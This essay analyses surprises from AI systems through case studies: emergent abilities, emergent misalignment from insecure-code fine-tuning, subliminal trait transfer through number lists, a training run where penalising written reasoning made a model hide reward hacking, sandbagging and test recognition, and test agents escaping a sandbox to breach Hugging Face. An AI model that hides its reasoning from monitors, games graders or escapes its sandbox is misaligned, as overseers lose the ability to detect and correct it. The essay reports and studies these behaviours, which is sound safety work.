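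Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most of the jumps, an overseer often has good reason to use the all-or-nothing score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a network attack that fails at the last step has failed. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The paper shows that a smoothly changing quantity lies beneath many jumps, but people can use that quantity as a warning only if they chose to track it, on the right task, before the jump.

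By February 2022, Anthropic's researchers had written that larger models would gain abilities nobody could name in advance. Because they already allowed for abilities they couldn't specify, a later jump was a situational surprise for them. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, what they lacked was often just a better measurement. Developers' expectations before GPT-3 are harder to establish. Some may have assumed that because loss fell smoothly, performance on every task would improve smoothly, and the addition results would have refuted that belief. Without forecasts from before those results, the kind of surprise those developers experienced is unknown.

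Ganguli and colleagues described another source of surprise that better scoring cannot remove. People can type anything into a language model, so its makers may not know about an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

### A steady trend and a burst of theorems

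Since 2025 the best-known forecasts of AI ability have used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates a task by how long skilled people take to do it, and a system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

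Extrapolation could have predicted this fairly well, depending on the growth rate a forecaster chose. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days that year. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the slower rate gives about seven and a half hours by November 2026, and the faster one gives 23.

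Dated forecasts show a similar pattern. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Given the November figure, the January forecast looks more accurate than Cotra's March assessment of it. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in between, and its estimate for the March model ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

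The trend has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a separate METR study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Forecasters had already considered a faster rate possible, and Cotra had raised the January forecast slightly because of it. Learning that the faster rate was correct is therefore a clear example of situational surprise.

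Progress on open problems in mathematics jumped in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

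The burst and the trend are compatible for much the same reason that the jumps in arithmetic were compatible with a smooth loss. A problem stays open until somebody has a complete proof, so a partial proof does not count. The best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the open problems, so if AI ability rises steadily past their level, many of these problems may be solved within a few months of one another. METR's scale is of little help here because it rates a task by how long people take to finish it, and nobody had solved these problems.

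The gains may also be narrower than the burst suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train AI systems on them. METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed new tests for AI and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

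Some people had expected AI to solve open problems. Epoch AI wrote on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems that AI seemed likely to soon solve problems no human had solved. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet at three to one that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, papers as good as the year's best. Those odds suggest he gave AI perhaps one chance in four of being able to do so.

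Earlier results also gave anyone who followed them months to adjust before the larger wave of October and November. In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen as unlikely to appear in training data, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. The announcement shook the mathematical world, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

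Many mathematicians were astonished all the same. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected the responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that two of the solutions used one of his favourite techniques, on problems he thought could hardly be farther apart. He already knew the technique, so his surprise was at how widely it applied.

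For developers and forecasters, the run of theorems was a situational surprise. They had expected something like it, but not so early or all at once. For mathematicians, the surprise was closer to fundamental because it challenged a belief about their own work. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, observes that mathematicians have pursued their goals mainly by proving theorems, and that solving a well-known open problem carried particular weight. This made sense as long as a new proof meant that somebody had understood something, an assumption that doctorates and peer review also relied on. Litt now thinks that the production of mathematical text is becoming disconnected from mathematical understanding, and calls for "a radical rethinking of our profession".

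The reaction also spread to other questions, as Lanir would have predicted. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson did not think the group spoke for the field. But a dispute about who should be doing mathematics is hard to explain if people had learned only that progress was a few years ahead of schedule.

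### Faulty code and hostile answers

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

The researchers then asked the model about other topics. Some of its answers praised the idea of AI enslaving humanity, and some gave dangerous advice in response to innocent questions. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in this way, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the model's rate was about 6 percent.

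Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user said it was for a computer security class. Because the insecure code was the same in both versions, the harm seems to have come from what the exchange implied about the assistant, which was quietly sabotaging its user in one version and helping a teacher in the other.

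Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence of what people believed beforehand. Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real results, which the respondents rated as highly surprising. They didn't know which results were real, so hindsight could not distort their answers. The team also found the effect by accident, which suggests that they had not expected it either.

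A high rating for surprise does not prove that the respondents had no explanation available, since they might have thought the result improbable for reasons they understood well. Some relevant ideas already existed. Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were harmless. Other writers had suggested that a language model plays characters it has learned from human text. From this, one could have reasoned that an assistant who sabotages code is a particular sort of character, who would also say unpleasant things about other subjects. Few people seem to have drawn that conclusion beforehand.

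Later work supports the explanation in terms of characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared the activity inside a model before and after fine-tuning and found patterns that correspond to characters, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the problem. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a pattern from one misaligned model to suppress misalignment in others trained on different data. These experiments locate the change quite well, but they explain less about why training on one narrow task should switch on a general character when a narrow bad habit would have fitted the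 examples equally well.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, studied models that learned to cheat on programming tests. These models also became misaligned in other ways, so engineers could not treat the cheating as an isolated problem. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly did not appear. That result is hard to explain if narrow training has only narrow effects.

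For most AI researchers in early 2025, emergent misalignment was therefore a fundamental surprise. The respondents had not expected it, and it overturned an assumption that affects how people screen training data, fix cheating and judge whether a fine-tuned model is safe. For those who already thought of language models as playing characters, it was a situational surprise. A developer who sees the same effect today should not be surprised, because the explanation has been known since 2025.

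### Owls in the numbers

Companies often train one model on the output of another, and they can filter out anything objectionable first. Filtering is a complete safeguard only if a trait passes from one model to the other through content that the filter can detect.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything except numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student started from the same model as the teacher. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

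The method also passed on misalignment. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, its students gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. They could not reliably find traces of the traits in the data, either by reading it or by asking other language models to look for them.

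The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and the student came from different base models. This is a clue to the mechanism, because if the teacher's preference for owls had produced a number pattern that any model could learn from, students built on other base models should have picked up the preference too.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for the condition, and a simplified version of it is short. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same parameters and that a small amount of training shifts the teacher's parameters by Δ. Let *J* be the table that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by *J*Δ. If the student learns to copy those outputs by reducing its squared error, its parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply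 the two movements together:

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student further from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Learning to copy number lists changes the same parameters that hold the preference for owls. A student that starts from different parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds. In a small demonstration, a student network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, although it had only copied the teacher's meaningless extra outputs on pictures of random noise.

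Nobody seems to have polled researchers about this result in advance, so what they expected has to be inferred mostly from what they did. Developers who relied on filtering acted as if a trait had to be visible in the data to be passed on. Some earlier evidence pointed the other way, since Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had shown in 2015 that a student model learns more from a teacher's full set of probabilities than from the right answers alone. But the students in the owl experiment were trained only on ordinary text, and lists of numbers would have looked like some of the safest text to use.

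The surprise was fundamental for developers who relied on filtering training data. None of their existing explanations allowed a preference for owls to pass from one model to another through number sequences. Accepting the result means asking where a training set came from as well as what it contains. The effect depends on the teacher and student having related base models, so a developer who uses unrelated ones can keep most of their earlier assumptions. A developer who trains each new model on the output of its predecessor may have to re-examine several generations of models.

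### A warning that did not prevent the mistake

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. One common problem is reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task properly. Developers can penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, but the model may then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts and go on taking them.

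Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. No production model came out of the run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

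The combined effect is larger than any of these figures suggests. If the 26 percent is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks about quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that hacking was declining.

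In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence about hacking, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

Others had clearly warned of this. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) found that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. The paper advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity that training could destroy. Its co-authors included several people from Google DeepMind, including Anca Dragan, who later co-wrote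 Google's account of the accident.

The surprise was situational, because Google's safety researchers had a hypothesis that predicted the effect. They did not know that this particular run exposed the reasoning to the penalty. They needed only one accurate line about the run's settings, and they would have believed it. Google presents the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and it did not need to revise that policy.

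A more basic belief may still have been wrong. The IT department in the hospital that Wears and Webb studied knew that undocumented software could cause trouble, and its only mistake was thinking it had none. Google's engineers may likewise have believed that they knew what each of their training runs rewarded. If they checked their other runs after finding this mistake, they treated it as evidence about how they keep track of training. If they only corrected the setting, another run could contain a similar mistake.

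### Driverless cars in a closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways. Several cars had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company said there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

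Waymo's 2017 safety report lists responding to work zones and following police officers' directions among the abilities the company tested. Waymo had therefore anticipated the possibility of a failure at a construction closure, so the surprise was situational, at least in kind.

How deep this surprise goes depends on why the cars went in. If they lacked up-to-date information about the closure, Waymo needs better notice of closures. If they detected the cones and patrol cars and drove on anyway, then an ability that worked in tests did not carry over to a freeway, and Waymo would have to find out which other abilities have the same weakness. The nationwide pause suggests that the company did not think the problem was limited to one stretch of California road.

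In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This figure is a reliable average over everything the cars do, somewhat like the smooth loss of a language model, but it did not indicate what they would do at a roadblock. A regulator who had looked only at the average might have been surprised in November, but would have had no reason to think the average was wrong.

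### Which surprises become known

These cases are a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to publish surprising results, journalists to report them, and other people to remember them. Each of the five became public by a different route.

| Case | Kind of surprise | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities, including the solved problems | Situational for developers, closer to fundamental for many mathematicians | Developers announced their successes, and METR published regular measurements |
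| Emergent misalignment | Fundamental for most researchers in early 2025 | Researchers came across it by accident and published it |
| Subliminal learning | Fundamental for developers who relied on filters | Researchers published an experiment |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Situational for safety researchers | Google disclosed it to explain a policy |
| Cars in a closed freeway | Situational in kind, with a depth that depends on the cause | It happened on a public road in front of the police |

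A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose researchers run 205 fine-tuning experiments, of which five refute a basic belief and 200 turn out roughly as expected. They publish four of the five surprises but only one in ten of the others. A reader sees 24 papers, four of them about fundamental surprises, and concludes that one experiment in six overturns a basic belief, when the true share is one in 41.

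When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing mathematics problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many others it had tried and failed to solve. The October release was more informative. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9 percent, and that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. Solving 372 open problems is extraordinary, but predicting how such a system will do on the next problem also requires knowing how many it attempted.

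Selection can also happen inside a single paper. Betley and colleagues reported both of their rates, but an author would naturally put the 20 percent from the hand-picked questions in the first chart, even though the 6 percent is a better guide to how such a model behaves in general.

However, a company may prefer not to disclose an embarrassing surprise, particularly one that happened internally and hurt nobody. Google disclosed its training mistake, but outsiders cannot tell how many comparable mistakes other developers have found and not disclosed. The published record could therefore exaggerate how often experiments overturn basic beliefs and understate how often ordinary things go wrong in training, which makes it a poor basis for estimating the ratio of fundamental to situational surprises.

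Selective publication does much less to weaken the claim that fundamental surprises happen at all. One sound experiment is enough to refute the belief that narrow training has only narrow effects, no matter how many uninteresting results go unpublished. For estimating how often such surprises happen, the poll on emergent misalignment is a better model than any collection of cases. If laboratories listed what they expected before each experiment and published every list and result, including the uninteresting ones, outsiders could count how often an unexpected result had no explanation on any list.

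Such a list would still omit surprises that nobody has tested for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model can. This matters to anyone who relies on reading that reasoning, but people learned of it only after the model's release because the test that measures it did not exist yet.

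## Which kind of surprise should overseers expect from more advanced AI?

Overseers should probably expect most surprises from more advanced AI to be situational, because somebody will already have described the hazard. They should also expect more fundamental surprises than operators of conventional automation faced, especially if they know little about how developers train and test the systems. This judgment is based on arguments, because the published cases are too selective to show the ratio of situational to fundamental surprises. Resilience engineers and AI researchers have made many of these arguments, mostly without using Lanir's terms.

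### Behaviour that nobody specified

When MCAS surprised pilots, people at Boeing knew what it did and could have explained it in a paragraph of the manual. Often nobody could write such a paragraph about a trained AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, explains that these systems learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Training optimises something measurable, such as predicting the next word, which matches only part of what developers want. After training, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

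One remedy that Eisenberg and colleagues rely on is bringing in the modeller who built the system. But they noted in 2019 that automated machine learning can produce models that are opaque even to their modellers, which weakens this remedy. A company that calls its AI supplier about strange behaviour may therefore reach someone equally puzzled.

A missing specification does not by itself make a surprise fundamental. Nobody specifies how a dog will behave, but a dog that steals a sausage doesn't contradict what people believe about dogs. Without a specification, overseers lose an easy way to check their beliefs before an event tests them.

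The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein thinks many people will be misled because they judge AI by comparing it with human beings. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a post on Hochstein's blog, Surfing Complexity, he points out that AI agents have used previously unknown software flaws to get past a company's security and finish a task, which would seem unreasonable in a human colleague. Hochstein expects more capable models to be harder to reason about, "akin to alien minds".

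But an overseer who gave up human analogies altogether would lose some correct predictions. The agents Hochstein had in mind were trying to get the answers to a test, a goal any teacher would understand, and only their methods were strange. The best explanation so far of emergent misalignment also relies on the idea that language models play characters from human text.

Overseers' knowledge of a system also goes out of date. Airline pilots can fly the same type of aircraft for many years, while AI developers may replace a model within months. Even a small change can alter behaviour that nobody is checking. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the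 same, so a customer who knew the old version well could not have detected the change from the scores. Frequent updates may therefore produce more fundamental surprises, but this is only an inference, and many updates probably change details that users can learn in a minute.

Unlike a pump, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being observed. According to Bengio and colleagues, it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A good test result can therefore mean that a system is safe or that it recognised the test.

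Overseers already know about this hazard, so another example would be a situational surprise, though a large enough one could still be fundamental. If a developer found that a model had recognised most of its safety tests for a year, every decision based on those tests would be in doubt, much as the discovery of channel 7 cast doubt on a year of alarm records. This is also an inference, based on how much overseers rely on tests.

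Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that surprise in crises is structural, because power, communications and other infrastructure depend on one another in ways nobody can fully foresee. They do not expect more advanced AI to remove such surprise. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warns of automated agents that cannot tell whether their model of the world fits the world they are in. Such an agent takes actions that would be correct in a different situation, so Woods sees a "huge premium" on reframing. He also thinks AI developers underestimate how often anomalies and exceptions occur in real work.

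These arguments give good reasons to expect more surprises, but not to expect fundamental ones. A cascade can spread through parts that engineers understand well, as much of the 2011 blackout did.

### Hazards that people have already described

Woods credits his warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described the danger of literal-minded machines in 1950. This supports expecting situational surprise, because a hazard described that long ago should not overturn anyone's understanding of machines. Google's training mistake and Waymo's trouble at a closed freeway also involved hazards that people had already written about.

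But a description has to be specific to be useful. Wiener's warning applies equally well to a thermostat, an airliner and a driverless car, so the owner of any of them could not have learned from it what to check. The overseer also has to know about the warning and believe it. A research paper can turn an event into a situational surprise for the few hundred people who took the paper seriously, while the same event remains a fundamental surprise for a hospital manager who has never heard of it.

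AI progress has been regular, which is another reason to expect situational surprises. METR's time horizons have followed a trend for years, though forecasters have mostly been wrong about its speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an older example. In mid-2022, machine-learning experts predicted that it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. The experts had anticipated the ability and were wrong only about the date, so even a large forecasting error can be situational. But overseers mostly worry about what a system will do with its abilities, which a trend in ability does not predict.

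### A model that allows anything

Overseers may also be hard to surprise fundamentally because they already expect AI to behave oddly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* calls current AI unpredictable and compares it to a child prodigy who surprises the family whenever they think they have figured the child out. Someone who believes this can't be fundamentally surprised, because nothing an AI system does would contradict the belief.

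Believing that AI might do anything isn't much of an advantage, because no incident would count against that belief. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes from the philosopher Karl Popper a question that scientists should ask of any result: what would the evidence look like if the hypothesis were wrong? A long run of accurate forecasts about AI might count against the belief, but someone would first have to make them.

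Suppose this overseer gives each of 100 possible kinds of incident a probability of 1 percent. The Shannon surprise is then 6.6 bits whichever kind occurs. A second overseer puts 80 percent on ten of the kinds, divided equally, and spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over the other 90. Her surprise is 3.6 bits when one of the ten occurs and 8.8 bits otherwise. If 80 percent of incidents are in fact among the ten, her surprise averages 4.7 bits. Her average is lower than the first overseer's as long as more than about 42 percent of incidents are among the ten. She also knows which ten alarms to install first, while the first overseer has no basis for choosing.

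The second overseer's beliefs are definite enough to use, which also leaves that overseer open to fundamental surprise. The first overseer can explain every accident by saying that AI is strange, which ends the inquiry much as blaming "human error" does. On this reasoning, expecting that anything could happen does not protect people from the fundamental surprise error, and may even make that error more likely.

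Expecting odd behaviour is more useful when overseers predict which kind of error they will see, because they can then learn from being wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goals or by acting incoherently. They divide a model's errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts. If a laboratory needs 50 vials, a system that always orders 60 has only bias, while one that orders 40 half the time and 60 the other half has only variance. The average squared error is 100 in both cases, but the two systems need different precautions. Running the second system several times would reveal the problem, but the first would give the same wrong answer every time, so somebody would have to check it by another method.

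### One breach and several overseers

The kind of surprise to expect also depends on who is overseeing the system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face called the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before", but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy were new, and that the lessons, such as isolating anything that executes code, were already known.

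OpenAI had evidence beforehand. About two months earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. They decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

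For the people at OpenAI who had seen these signs, the breach was mostly a situational surprise. They knew that agents could get out, but not how far they would go. The breach still unsettled OpenAI enough that it paused some of its model work and began to re-evaluate its safety practices. Its investigation found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. Researchers had known about reward hacking for years, so this finding fitted ideas they already had.

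Hochstein's post discusses Boris Tane's proposal to let agents respond first when software breaks and call a person only when they cannot fix it. A company that adopts this plan with similar agents probably believes that an agent whose tools fail will stop and ask for help. OpenAI's training run suggests that broken tools may instead prompt an agent to look for another way in. If that happened, the company would have to reconsider its agents' permissions, its monitoring and its whole emergency plan, so its surprise would be fundamental. The surprise would be situational for a company that already treated agents as potentially hostile software, because it would only have to add this behavior to its list of threats.

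A regulator might be surprised for a different reason if it wrote its rules on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to the public when the developer releases it. The main intruder at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The regulator would have to rethink when oversight should begin as well as which tests to require. It would also have had difficulty anticipating the intrusion because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers often don't disclose the safety problems they know about from development.

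| Overseer | Likely belief before the breach | What has to change | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who saw the early signs | Agents sometimes get out, but the test can safely continue | The estimate of how far agents will go, and the rules for stopping a test | Mostly situational |
| A company that lets agents make repairs (imagined) | An agent whose tools fail will ask for help | Permissions, monitoring and emergency plans | Fundamental |
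| A regulator that oversees releases (imagined) | The public is safe until release | The point at which oversight begins | Fundamental |

The second and third rows are illustrations, because classifying a real company or regulator would require dated evidence of what it believed. Officials' actual response may have been closer to situational surprise. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents, which are ordinary ways to establish facts.

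Early disclosure could turn some of these fundamental surprises into situational ones, as it could have done with Boeing's MCAS. If customers learn before signing a contract that agents may look for ways around a broken tool, they can plan for it. This is an inference from the Boeing case, and disclosure works only for behaviour the developer has already noticed.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that financial regulators' rules on operational resilience focus mainly on outages, while an AI service can be "continuously available and continuously wrong". The service's developers know that models give confident wrong answers, but a supervisor that assumes a service is working because it responds would have to change how it measures failure.

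### Can AI respond to a fundamental surprise?

Eisenberg and colleagues claimed in 2019 that even the most advanced AI models "cannot respond to fundamental surprise". They reasoned that only Type-2 feedback, in which a person rebuilds the model, can deal with such surprise. They wrote that AI systems could not, at the time, adapt their internal structure on their own.

Part of this claim is true by definition, since Eisenberg and colleagues call a surprise fundamental when somebody has to rebuild the model. The rest describes the technology of 2019, when a typical system adjusted numbers within a structure that people had chosen. A current AI agent can read a complaint that a hurricane map stops at 60 degrees north, rewrite the mapping program and test the result, so it can do some of the work they reserved for the human modeller. The claim still holds for a fixed forecasting model in a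 control room, but no longer for AI in general.

The mathematical results of 2026 make the general limit look even less plausible. AI systems found proofs that specialists had missed for decades, so they can produce ideas that no expert had thought of. That ability would be useful after an accident, when people tend to base their explanations on the mental model that has just failed. But mathematicians had stated those problems in advance, and they can check a proof step by step. After a fundamental surprise, people may not know what question to ask, and they have to give up something they had relied on.

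Experiments with AI research agents suggest that they are weak at giving up beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026) reports that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of their reasoning records and revised a refuted belief in only 26 percent. The pattern held across all the prompting methods and tool set-ups tested.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), a newer experiment, changed the evidence itself, giving agents three versions of each biological dataset. In the first, the researchers shuffled and renamed things without affecting the evidence, and 98 percent of answers stayed the same, as they should. In the second, they removed the evidence for the expected answer, yet agents built on Claude models still earned 77 percent of the benchmark's credit. The agents had registered the loss but often kept their answer. In the third,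 the researchers reversed the evidence, and many answers still did not change. In most of the runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with established knowledge, which a biologist might reasonably cite as grounds for distrusting the data.

An investigator who behaves like this would be a poor partner after a fundamental surprise. People fixate too, as the crew did when they shut down a healthy engine over an imaginary fuel leak. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* describes this fixation in both human responders and AI coding tools, and gives it as a reason to have several people work on an incident.

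Requiring agents to state their beliefs seems to help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence without stating a belief and updating it. When a protocol required it to do so, it tied every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents write their hypotheses as causal models, whose predictions an experiment can refute. These methods make revision easier to see and check, but they don't show that an agent can find the right hypothesis when all its current ones are wrong.

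Researchers have barely begun to test which kind of surprise more advanced AI will produce. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) examined whether a model that had read only Earth-centred astronomy could arrive at a Sun-centred system. The model produced occasional fragments about a moving Earth, but there was no evidence that it reasoned coherently towards the new theory. It had only 110 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

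*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a larger model trained only on text written before 1913. It needs about 30 percent more bits to encode each byte of text from after that date. This is a form of Shannon surprise, which measures how badly the model predicts later writing, not whether it could replace a theory. A better test would be to give such a model later experimental results and see whether it abandons the physics of its time.

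Even an AI system that can reframe may not help a team do so. Woods reports a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed depending on the difficulty of the problem, and AI explanations did not improve joint performance. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that people set the goals and limits in unexpected crises because people are better at reinterpreting a situation, though they admit that stress and too much information make people worse at it. Hochstein fears that agents will try to repair a fault and make it worse before anyone calls a person, who will then have to understand both the fault and the repairs.

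A trial could give teams of investigators the records of real past accidents in the order the records became available. Some teams would have an AI assistant and others would not. The assistant's training data must not include anything about the accidents. The trial would measure how long each team took to abandon its first explanation and how often it abandoned a correct one.

### A forecasting test

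Overseers could tell which kind of surprise they are getting if they recorded their expectations first. Before each release, the developer, some of its customers and a group of outside forecasters would separately list the kinds of incident they expected over the next six months. They would give each kind a probability and include an "other" category. An independent party would keep the dated lists.

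The categories have to be narrow. "The model behaves badly" would cover everything and leave "other" empty, so each entry should name a mechanism and a precaution. At the end of the six months, raters who did not know who had written each list would match the incidents to the categories. They would then record three things:

1. What share of the incidents fell under "other".
2. How long it took to find an explanation that correctly predicted something new.
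3. Whether the local fix worked, or similar incidents continued after it.

An incident filed under "other" may need only a new entry on the list and a small patch, so it isn't necessarily a fundamental surprise. The evidence is stronger if an unlisted incident takes weeks to explain and keeps recurring in new forms after each patch. A listed incident that persists after several repairs may also be a fundamental surprise, because its cause may differ from the one its label implies.

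One release would give only a rough estimate. If 6 of 30 incidents (20 percent) fell under "other", the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent. Results from many releases would show whether the share rises as systems become more capable. No single measure would be enough, because the share could also fall as the lists get longer, and explanations could come faster because AI helps find them. Comparing developers' lists with customers' lists would show whether customers are surprised by things that developers expected.

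Parts of this test exist, and the closest match is probably the method proposed in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). One group would write detailed disaster scenarios, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate their likelihood and cost. The paper sorts events into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined and those that have happened. Each round of scenarios should move some events out of the first group. The method is meant to estimate losses, though, and does not keep a running count of the incidents that forecasters missed.

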